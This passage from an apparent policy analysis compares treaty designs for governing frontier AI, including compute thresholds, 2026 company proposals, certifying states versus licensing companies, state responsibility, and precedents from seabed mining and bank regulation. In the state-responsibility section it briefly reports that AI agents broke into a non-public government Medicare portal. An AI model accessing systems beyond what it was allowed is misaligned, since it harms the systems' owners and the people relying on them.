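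A low threshold suits a ban because it leaves a margin for error, but in a licensing system it would cover developers who are far from the frontier. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in around a week. The same chips would reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day. Regulators following Miotti's draft would have to supervise anyone who could rent them for that long.

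Any fixed computation threshold would soon correspond to a higher level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. This is one reason their treaty restricts research as well as training.

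Whoever can change the threshold therefore has power over companies. Miotti's draft gives this power to a yearly conference in Geneva, and later to the planned agency. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the safety institutes but give no procedure for settling disagreements among them.

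Lowering a threshold is easier in a treaty that bans frontier work than in one that licenses it. A licensed company may have spent heavily on a training run that takes months, and it would want a guarantee that nobody could move the threshold partway through. Raising the threshold could be just as contentious, because it might free the company's competitors from needing a licence.

### The company plans of 2026

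The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published plans in the summer of 2026, while the US government was restricting access to some of their models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three want outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. They disagree about whether the government should make the final decision.

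Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the government the most power. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he would require qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw it from use. Amodei compares the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

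Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out a framework for increasingly capable systems, aimed mainly at the US federal government. It amounts to national licensing of models, even though the government would exercise it through a power to block them. Other governments would have no vote on a model that the US had cleared.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a less forceful body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Laboratories would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis, who predicts in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence is probably only a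 few years away, hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

The reviews could later become a condition of access to the American market, according to Axios. That would make them a national licence for each model. Foreign developers would need to pass to sell to American customers, so the American body would have influence well beyond the United States, but it could not stop a foreign company from training a model or selling it elsewhere. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

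Altman's plan is the most international of the three and the hardest to classify. He raised it with heads of government at the G7 summit in June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports discussion there of an international forum, potentially led by the United States, that could set global standards. In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, he proposed that the forum set standards, analyse risks and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) adds that Altman thought the forum could act as a "governance mechanism over the labs".

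Axios describes the forum as one that "certifies countries, companies and safety standards". If it did certify companies, it would be the only international body in the 2026 plans that judged them individually. But in his own sentence about companies, Altman offers them access to AI, which is what a bank needs if it wants to use a frontier model. A laboratory that wants to train one needs permission, or at least nobody to stop it. Cutting off access would do little to a company that builds its own frontier models. Excluding it from foreign markets would hurt it more, and Axios lists markets as part of the forum's leverage.

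OpenAI's other statements point towards national control. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls national legislation "critical" for a US-led international framework and wants federal experts to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's domestic plan, published in June, would not let the government's evaluator block a model's deployment. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to want an international forum to have that power.

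Altman's position had therefore shifted since 2023, when he and his colleagues wanted an international authority that could restrict deployment. The forum might still gain real powers if governments insisted. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if the result was enforceable.

The three 2026 plans would also apply later in a model's development than Miotti's and MIRI's drafts, which would stop the largest training runs from starting. A treaty that used a pre-release test as its licence would need another rule to cover models that a company never releases.

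### Why international licensing is missing

None of the ten proposals clearly contains a full system for sorting companies into tiers. OpenAI's 2023 essay and Altman's forum could develop into one, but neither explains who would grant permission or how a decision would bind a company. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors could approve particular training runs, but only below the frontier. MAGIC would hold an exclusive right that no company could apply for.

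Precedent explains part of this. Miotti borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and MIRI's draft adds lessons from American and Soviet arms control, so both start from promises between states. The larger reason is probably that people who trust companies with frontier AI tend to trust national regulators too, while those who want a powerful international body mostly think private frontier work is too dangerous to allow. International licensing appeals to someone who accepts private frontier development but doubts that governments will judge their own companies fairly. That position is coherent, but none of these proposals turns it into a treaty.

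The table groups the ten proposals by the design each most resembles. A company that may train only small models does not count as a permitted frontier developer.

| Proposal | Who has duties | Who gives or refuses permission | Threshold | Who may do frontier work | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI essay, 2023 | AI projects, with countries implementing the rules | Unclear; an international authority could restrict deployment | No figure | Projects that meet safety standards | Unclear, national or international licensing |
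| Miotti | States | Each state, between the two thresholds | Regulation above 10²¹ FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Nobody | Ban, with national regulation below it |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | States | The treaty gives MAGIC an exclusive right | A set amount of computation | MAGIC | International monopoly |
| ControlAI | Companies, under national law | National regulator | 10²⁵ FLOP for training | Licensed developers, short of superintelligence | National licensing |
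| Belfield | States and companies | National regulators, with international monitoring | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Approved developers, later an allied partnership | National licensing with certification, then an allied project |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States | Safety institutes assess models, states enforce pauses | Set by the institutes | Developers whose models the institutes accept | National licensing, approximately |
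| Scher and colleagues | States | American and Chinese inspectors, between the two thresholds | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Nobody, apart from exceptions for specific activities | Ban, with approval of smaller runs |
| Amodei, 2026 | Companies, under US law | US government agency | Frontier models | Developers, subject to a block on dangerous models | National licensing of models |
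| Hassabis, 2026 | Companies, voluntarily at first | US standards body, if review becomes mandatory | Frontier models | Developers, with review before release | National licensing of models, if mandatory |
| Altman's forum, 2026 | Participating states and companies | Unclear; the forum would control access to AI | Advanced models | Unclear | Unclear, probably national licensing with conditions on access |

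## Certifying states instead of companies, and who answers for a breach

International licensing has few advocates, and Trager and colleagues give the fullest reasons for avoiding it. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge governments and leave companies to national regulators. This is the strongest rival to company-level tiering because it keeps some international scrutiny while governments give up less. Both designs still need a way to deal with a government that breaks its promises.

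### How the International AI Organization would work

The IAIO would first write minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and national regulators, with help from regulators and the companies. Each participating state would put the standards into its own law and run its own licensing system.

The IAIO's auditors would have to examine practice as well as the text of the law, because a government could easily pass a good law that nobody applies. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The FATF reads a country's laws, assesses the country against eleven practical outcomes, and publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls.

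Participating states would enforce certification through trade. Under the import bans, a carmaker that used a model from an uncertified state to design its cars could not sell them in participating states. This would be hard to police. Timber certifiers can follow wood from the forest to the shop because every dealer holds a certificate, but a model may have written a few hundred lines of a product's software without leaving any trace. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Chips are easier to control, and governments already have groups that coordinate exports of nuclear, chemical and missile technology. Members of these groups follow a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing seller.

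In a stronger version of the plan, a state can hold a certificate only if its own law already contains the trade bans. Punishing a treaty violator usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Under this version the punishment would happen by default, and a government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified state would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left. If the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to stop importing American AI or lose its own certificate, and many would probably drop the rule instead.

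The bans would also have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its agreements allow restrictions that protect life or essential security, but its panels may ask how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much trade the ban restricts and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect effective bans to pass this test. Showing that no milder measure was reasonably available could be harder than they suggest, because banning one careless company's products restricts less trade than banning products from its whole country.

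### The aviation precedent

The closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits governments, not airlines. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, a guide to its audit programme, describes the aim as assessing a state's capability to oversee safety. Auditors look at eight "critical elements", of which five concern rules and institutions, such as aviation legislation, and three concern practice, such as licensing and fixing known safety problems. In the cycle that ended in December 2010, ICAO did about 40 audits a year, and every member had to host at least one. It has since moved to continuous monitoring, which had been running for ten years by the time of its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

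ICAO cannot ground an airline, so it relies on its members to act. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether a country's oversight meets ICAO standards and can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the standards behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

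Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The record is impressive, but aircraft, radar and pilot training all improved over the same period, and ICAO's audit programme is only about 25 years old. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. As they acknowledge, it is difficult to know how much this reduced money laundering.

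Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a home regulator is close to an important company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. Other governments could protect their own airspace by grounding the plane, but they could not protect themselves in the same way from a dangerous AI model that a company trained and ran abroad.

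### Testing the case against direct licensing

The case for certifying states assumes that international inspectors could leak technical secrets, that only states can punish companies, and that governments guard their sovereignty.

To check a model thoroughly, inspectors may need to see how the company trained it, and an inspector who learns a better algorithm can remember it and take it home. Hackers could also steal the inspectorate's records. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn nuclear secrets. In their design, national regulators deal with the companies and act as a "firewall" between the laboratories and international staff.

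The firewall would be incomplete, because the IAIO would need to know something about the frontier to write good standards. To keep a compute threshold up to date, for example, it would need to learn how much more efficient training had become. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new threshold without explaining it, or brief only the IAIO's director and a few staff, as intelligence services do with the IAEA. In some cases, regulators could use a model's training computation and benchmark scores to estimate the efficiency gain without seeing the algorithm.

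Many checks reveal much less than a full safety test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also limit the flow of data in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Neither check requires access to the company's code. A model could be tested on secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. In 2024, however, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of these methods needed years of development, and that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

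The risk of leaks is therefore a strong reason not to let foreign officials read a laboratory's code, but a weak reason to stop them from counting its chips or testing its locks. A licensing body could base much of its decision on computation and physical security, and rely on the home regulator for tests that need deeper access.

An international body has no police or prisons. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but Trager and colleagues consider this route too slow and political for AI, and the United States and China could each veto any action. States must therefore enforce decisions about companies, as they would under international licensing, but this does not mean that states must also make those decisions. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found international treaties with a trade component much more likely to achieve their aims, but governments could use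 trade sanctions under either system, by attaching import bans to a company's licence or to a state's certificate.

Sovereignty is the hardest objection to overcome. Certification lets governments choose how to regulate and keep foreign officials out of their leading laboratories, and the United States and China can both afford capable regulators. But governments already admit international inspectors to private chemical plants, so they could conceivably accept inspection alone. Certification would also be intrusive, because the IAIO would audit the American regulator and, under the stronger version of the plan, would in effect tell Congress which trade bans to pass. The leading governments would probably most resist losing the final decision about their most valuable companies.

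Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor companies for any state that asks, which is a large concession on this point. This would save small states money and reassure other countries that the companies faced fair scrutiny. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its work to lift inspections and doubted that people would trust a sign saying the building's owner had inspected the lift. The comparison weakens the case for certification, because a government that regulates its own national champion is in much the same position as the owner.

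They also consider making trade conditional on this monitoring, but warn that it would be controversial and might make the IAIO's certificate less attractive. An IAIO with its own company inspectors would already have most of the staff an international licensing body needs, but it would still need states to agree to obey its findings.

### When a state answers for a company

*Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* sets out general rules for when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Under these articles, a state is responsible if it breaches an international obligation through conduct that the law treats as its own. The UN's International Law Commission completed the articles in 2001, and the International Court of Justice said in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that they largely reflect customary law, which binds states even without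 a treaty.

A private company's conduct counts as the state's own in only a few situations: when the state has given the company governmental powers, when the company acted on the state's instructions or under its control, or when the state adopts the conduct afterwards. A licence alone is not enough, just as a driving licence does not make the government responsible for a driver's accidents. State ownership alone is not enough either.

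Usually, a state answers for its own failure to supervise the company. The standard is due diligence. The court explained that a state is not responsible merely because harm occurs, but is responsible if it failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent it. Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* says this requires legislation, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them, along with enough vigilance to make the system work. Creating a regulator that does not function in practice would not meet the standard. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that the court extended the duty to the activities of private actors. States that sponsor seabed mining companies have a similar duty.

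This would be hard to apply to AI today. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports, for example, that OpenAI admitted its agents had broken into a non-public Medicare portal belonging to the Australian government. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government ordered the intrusion, so Australia would have to prove that the United States had a duty to prevent such intrusions and did too little. But no treaty defines what a careful government must do about AI agents, and the court's opinion is not binding and concerned the climate.

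*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. The argument is ambitious because lawyers still disagree about the principle's legal status. Even if a court accepted it, the duty would leave open whether a government should license laboratories and how large a training run it should allow. A treaty could specify both, giving other states a much clearer standard for judging whether a government had been diligent.

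### A laboratory exceeds its permitted run

Suppose an international body licenses a laboratory to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model is still improving when it reaches that limit, so the laboratory continues to 3 × 10²⁶. The body discovers this and revokes the licence, but the laboratory's home state, afraid of losing its lead in AI, refuses to act.

The laboratory has broken the terms of its licence and, if the treaty works as intended, its home state's law, but not the treaty itself, because it is not a party to it. Whether the home state has broken the treaty depends on what it promised. If it promised to take all reasonable measures, a sound law, a competent regulator and regular checks would probably be enough, even though the laboratory cheated. If it guaranteed that no run would exceed its limit, it was in breach as soon as the laboratory passed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A guarantee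 would give governments strong reasons both to watch their companies and to refuse to sign.

The refusal is simpler because it is the state's own conduct. International law treats regulators, ministers and courts as organs of the state, so a state that has promised to enforce revocations breaks the treaty if they do nothing. It is still in breach if its own law gives the regulator no power to close a data centre, or if one of its judges has blocked the order. If the government took over the model and defended the run as its own, the state might also become responsible for the original overrun. Iran became responsible in this way for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran after its government endorsed the militants who had seized it in 1979.

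The home state would then have to end the breach and make full reparation. Reparation starts with restoring the earlier situation where possible, which could mean deleting the model's weights. It also includes compensation for financial losses, although there may not be any yet.

If the treaty protected a collective interest, any party could demand that the breach stop, even if that party had not been harmed. States that count as injured could also take countermeasures, which means temporarily suspending obligations they owe to the offending state, such as a promise to sell it chips. They would first have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although they could take urgent steps to protect their rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force.

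A rival could not easily use this rule to justify an oversized training run, because it would owe the training limit to every party, not just the offender. The separate law of treaties might allow the rival to suspend the whole treaty after a serious breach. But then nothing in the treaty would limit the rival's training either, and the race would resume.

These remedies are also slow. International courts need the consent of the states involved, and a case can last for years, whereas the laboratory might finish its run in weeks. Treaties can replace the general rules with special ones, and an AI treaty would need to. It could require data centres to cut off a laboratory as soon as its licence was revoked, and require other parties to stop chip deliveries if the home state did not enforce the revocation within a fixed number of days.

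Under certification, if a government refused to act against a laboratory's breach, the IAIO would withdraw the state's certificate, and trade bans already written into other countries' laws would take effect. Nobody would have to prove legal responsibility or win a court case. To spare the country's careful companies, a treaty could first ban only the laboratory's products and extend the ban to the whole country if its government still refused to act.

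No version would work equally well against every state. A small country could not do without access to chips and foreign markets. If the United States refused to act, other countries would have to give up some of the best models and confront the country whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

### Military and state-run projects

Trager and colleagues give three reasons for limiting the IAIO to civilian AI: private companies were building most of the leading models, civilian regulation already had political momentum, and arms control tends to be slow. They cite estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion.

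Import bans would do little to stop a government that moved a project to its defence ministry, because an army does not need to export its models. Limits on chip sales would work better, but only against a country that could not make its own chips. Under the law of state responsibility, a defence ministry is an organ of the state, so if its laboratory exceeded a training limit, other governments could hold the state responsible without showing that anyone had supervised the laboratory badly. Responsibility is therefore easiest to establish for military projects, but a treaty covering only civilian projects would not limit them.

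Trager and colleagues reply that armed forces rely heavily on civilian technology, so civilian safety rules would indirectly improve military systems. They add that inspectors could test their methods on companies before governments tried them on armies. Both points are reasonable, but a state could still run a secret military project to build systems more advanced than any civilian ones.

A better reply is to track the hardware regardless of who owns it. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of specialised AI chips, partly because it could support later agreements on military AI. Scher and Thiergart go further and design their checks for a world in which governments run or direct the main AI projects and try hard to cheat. Inspectors would first find the chips and then verify that nobody was using them for a forbidden run. This would close much of the gap if governments allowed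 inspectors into military data centres. Several draft treaties, including Miotti's and MIRI's, already cover military AI, but they would require much more of governments than a civilian regime would.

### Regulators without independence

Certification and national licensing both assume that a government can supervise its own companies honestly. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for preventing superintelligence, relies on national regulators that are independent of politics and powerful enough to dissolve companies.

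This assumption fits China badly. Chinese regulators work within a system led by the Communist Party, and their priorities can change with the Party's. In 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, shortly after its founder had publicly criticised financial regulation. This showed that they could act against a large company, but a treaty could not count on them to do so when the Party wanted a laboratory to succeed. China also tends to enforce its existing AI rules in campaigns, and unevenly between them.

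Local officials who depend on a successful laboratory for growth and prestige might also delay inspections or help it hide a large run. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. Companies can also evade the rules without official help. The shopping company Pinduoduo released apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data, and its internal oversight did not prevent this.

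One proposed reply is to require regulators to be competent and open to verification rather than independent. China's civilian nuclear industry offers a precedent, since its regulators answer to the government but still work with IAEA inspectors. The precedent is limited because China, as one of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and an AI treaty could not let a government choose which laboratories to show. An AI inspectorate could also offer local officials training and equipment, which would give it a tactful way to observe them.

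Another suggestion is to rely on Beijing's central inspection teams and the Party committees already inside many technology companies. This could work well against a disobedient company or province. But it would make matters worse if the central government itself decided to cheat, because the same officials would control both the laboratory and the evidence. The temptation to cheat may also grow as China makes more of its own advanced chips and has less to lose from export limits.

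The United States has the same problem as China. In the summer of 2026, its executive branch made the government's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with no independent AI regulator involved. An international auditor that required regulators to be formally independent might have to fail both leading AI powers. The auditor would do better to ask for evidence that a regulator had stopped or changed a project its government wanted, and to check a sample of laboratories itself.

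## Existing regimes that license or rank companies across borders

Few AI proposals favour international licensing, but an international body already licenses companies to explore the deep seabed. It grants them exclusive rights to areas of the ocean floor and can revoke them. Banking and chip exports offer weaker precedents. Financial regulators rank the world's most important banks without a treaty, and a short-lived American export rule ranked countries and companies together.

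### How a mining company gets a seabed contract

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, belongs to no state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it is the "common heritage of mankind", and the International Seabed Authority controls access to its minerals. Companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the floor of the Pacific that contain nickel, cobalt and copper. The rules are in Part XI of the convention and a 1994 agreement that revised it. The Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the United Nations Convention* (2025) combines the two into a single text.

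Under Article 153, a company can apply only if a state party sponsors it, normally the company's state of nationality. The company submits a plan of work, evidence of its finances and technical ability, and a fee of $500,000 for a nodule site. A commission of experts then reviews the application. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's Council of 36 states can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority, which must include a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan passes automatically.

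This makes it hard for governments to block a qualified company for political reasons. An AI licensing body would face the same risk of political blocking, since the governments on its council might have their own laboratories to protect. But automatic approval would be reckless for a training run that experts did not fully understand. An AI treaty would need the opposite default, so that a company got no permission if the council was deadlocked.

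The successful applicant signs a contract with the Authority. Exploration contracts last 15 years. The contract gives the company international rights and duties of its own. The Authority can inspect the company's equipment and fine it, and can end the contract after serious, persistent and wilful violations. Except in emergencies, the Authority can't enforce either penalty until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to challenge it before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. An AI treaty could keep this right of appeal, but a training run might finish before the case did, so a suspension would have to take effect without waiting for the appeal.

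A sponsor can also withdraw, and the company then loses its contract unless it finds another sponsoring state within six months. An AI laboratory could reasonably have the same chance to find a new sponsor, as long as it stopped frontier work in the meantime.

By July 2026 the International Seabed Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). None of the contracts permits commercial mining.

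### Two sites of equal value

When a developed state or a company it sponsors applies to the International Seabed Authority for a nodule site, the proposed area must be large enough for two mining operations. The Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024) gives a limit of 150,000 square kilometres for the whole area. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over the survey data behind the estimate. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve, and the applicant explores the other. Because the applicant does not know which part it will get, it has little reason to make one worse.

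The reserved parts go into what the International Seabed Authority (2022) calls a "site bank", which is open only to developing countries and the Enterprise, a mining company that the convention creates for the Authority. For two other kinds of deposit, an applicant can offer the Enterprise a stake in a joint venture instead of a second site.

The system has given developing countries access to good sites, but not the ships or money to use them, so they have worked with foreign companies. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), for example, holds a contract for reserved sites under Nauru's sponsorship and is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The convention reserves these sites for companies that a developing state sponsors and "effectively" controls. In practice, the Authority has accepted registration and regulation by the state as control, without asking who owns the shares.

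If a treaty reserved some computing power for poorer countries, a rich laboratory could likewise set up a subsidiary in a small country and use the reserved share itself, unless eligibility depended on who owned the company. Chips also lose most of their value within a few years, whereas nodules can be left on the seabed until a country is ready to mine them.

### Limits on monopoly

Article 6 of the convention's Annex III is meant to stop one country from taking the best sites. The Authority can refuse a nodule application if the sponsoring state's existing and proposed sites would together fill more than 30% (120,000 square kilometres) of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around the proposed site. It can also refuse if the state already holds 2% of the whole unreserved seabed. The Authority may waive both limits if it decides that approval would not let the state monopolise mining or shut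 others out.

These limits count sites by sponsoring state and do not apply to reserved areas. The Metals Company has a second subsidiary, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., which Tonga sponsors, and both subsidiaries explore reserved areas. A company can therefore control several sites through several sponsors without reaching either limit.

Counting licences by state made sense when negotiators feared that a few industrial countries would divide up the ocean, but it would be a poor way to limit concentration in AI. A cap on each state's licences would restrict the United States, which has several frontier developers, but would not stop one developer from collecting licences through subsidiaries in other countries. An AI treaty would have to count subsidiaries together with their parent.

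### What a sponsor has to do

Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, could not pay for a serious mining accident. After it raised this problem in 2010, the International Seabed Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber what duties a sponsoring state has. The Chamber answered unanimously in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

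The Chamber found that a sponsoring state owes due diligence, as other states do when their companies might cause harm, but does not guarantee the company's good behaviour. A private agreement with the company does not fulfil this duty by itself, partly because outsiders could not easily check its terms. Riskier activities require more care, and the standard can become stricter as scientific knowledge improves.

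A sponsor also has some duties that do not depend on the company's conduct. It must take precautions when the evidence of harm is uncertain, make sure the company assesses its environmental impact, and give victims a way to claim compensation.

These duties are the same for rich and poor sponsors. The Chamber worried that companies would otherwise look for sponsors "of convenience", as shipowners register their vessels in countries with light rules. Belfield's compute havens are the AI equivalent, and an AI treaty should also impose the same duties on every sponsor. A small country could sponsor a laboratory if it had enough expertise to supervise it, perhaps with inspectors borrowed from an international body.

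The opinion leaves a gap in liability when a sponsor has done everything required of it and the company cannot pay for all the damage, because nobody has to pay the rest. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover the gap. For AI the gap could be much larger, because the damage from a catastrophic accident could exceed the assets of any developer. A fund could help with ordinary losses, but the treaty would have to rely on prevention for catastrophic ones.

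The Chamber considered states that might be too weak to supervise a company. The United States and China are the likely sponsors of frontier laboratories, and the problem there would be whether they were willing to supervise them.

### The Metals Company turns to the United States

The Metals Company wants to start commercial mining, but the Authority has never finished the rules for it. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Council two years to complete them. The Council missed that deadline and again failed to finish the rules at its July 2026 meeting, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. More than 40 governments have taken positions against deep-sea mining in international waters, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, so the delay is partly due to a policy disagreement.

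The Metals Company could also seek a licence from the United States, because the country has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The 1994 agreement removed several provisions that industrial countries disliked, including compulsory transfers of mining technology, but the US Senate still did not approve it. The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license seabed mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make such mining easier. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that The Metals Company announced shortly afterwards that it would seek permission through its American subsidiary.

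The Authority could not stop the United States from considering the application, so it turned to the company's existing contracts. In July 2025 the Council asked for information from contractors at risk of breaking their obligations. NORI replied that the Council's decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the commission of experts told NORI that it was one of two contractors whose compliance needed specific attention, and gave it until the end of May to answer questions.

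NORI sued the Authority on 5 June, asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry and prevent it from affecting the renewal of NORI's expiring contract. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), dated 18 July, reports that the judges unanimously granted part of NORI's request. They ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and allow a reasonable time for answers, but did not suspend the inquiry.

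The Chamber cannot review how the Authority uses its discretion. It can review whether the procedure was fair, and it has treated fair procedure as the company's right. An AI licensing body would probably need a similar court. Laboratories will not accept a licence that an international official can withdraw without explanation, and governments that distrust the body would have reason to support an independent check. The court's judges would need access to confidential technical evidence, and the court would have to decide cases much faster.

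The Council renewed NORI's contract at the same July meeting, extending it by five years according to PINA, a Pacific news association. Nauru, which now uses the name Naoero, welcomed the decision. The Assay's *The Metals Company and Nauru Sign Updated Sponsorship Agreement* reports that the revised agreement keeps Nauru's existing financial benefits and adds "continuity benefits" once commercial production begins. Nauru, which has to supervise the company, therefore gains financially if mining goes ahead.

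The company has also advanced in the United States. NOAA certified its exploration application, and conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had not given the public the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity press release). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies have followed. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of the American process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). Impossible Metals has an application before the Authority and another under American rules for seabed off American Samoa (JD Supra, *Deep sea mining in 2026*, 2026).

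Leaving the Authority's system may not free a mining project from international law. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental impact are customary law and bind the United States anyway. If so, a government that issues its own licences takes on more responsibility, because no international body shares the supervision. AI has no settled body of law comparable to this environmental law, so a laboratory that left a licensing treaty would no longer be bound by most of the specific rules.

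The episode is a serious warning for international licensing, because the Authority had a treaty, a court and signed contracts, and a company could still seek a better offer from a powerful state outside the treaty. A state outside an AI treaty would not even have to claim rights over an international area, since the laboratory's data centres would be on its own territory. The Authority also lost some of its appeal by taking decades to write its rules, and an AI body that was as slow would give companies a strong case for going elsewhere.

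### Ranking banks without a treaty

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. The G20 governments set it up in 2009, and its charter, by its own terms, creates no legal rights or obligations. Every year the FSB publishes a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. Banks do not apply to be on the list and cannot refuse to be included.

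The FSB published the latest list on 25 November 2026, with the same 29 banks as the year before. The table combines the groups in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report, with the extra capital that international standards require for each group. Capital here means shareholders' money that can absorb losses, measured as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk.

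| Tier | Extra capital | Number of banks | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | 0 | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | 5 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | 16 | Including Bank of Communications, Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

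In 2026, BNP Paribas moved up a tier on the Financial Stability Board's list of global systemically important banks, and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down. Regulators deliberately keep the top tier empty so that JPMorgan would face a higher capital requirement if it grew further.

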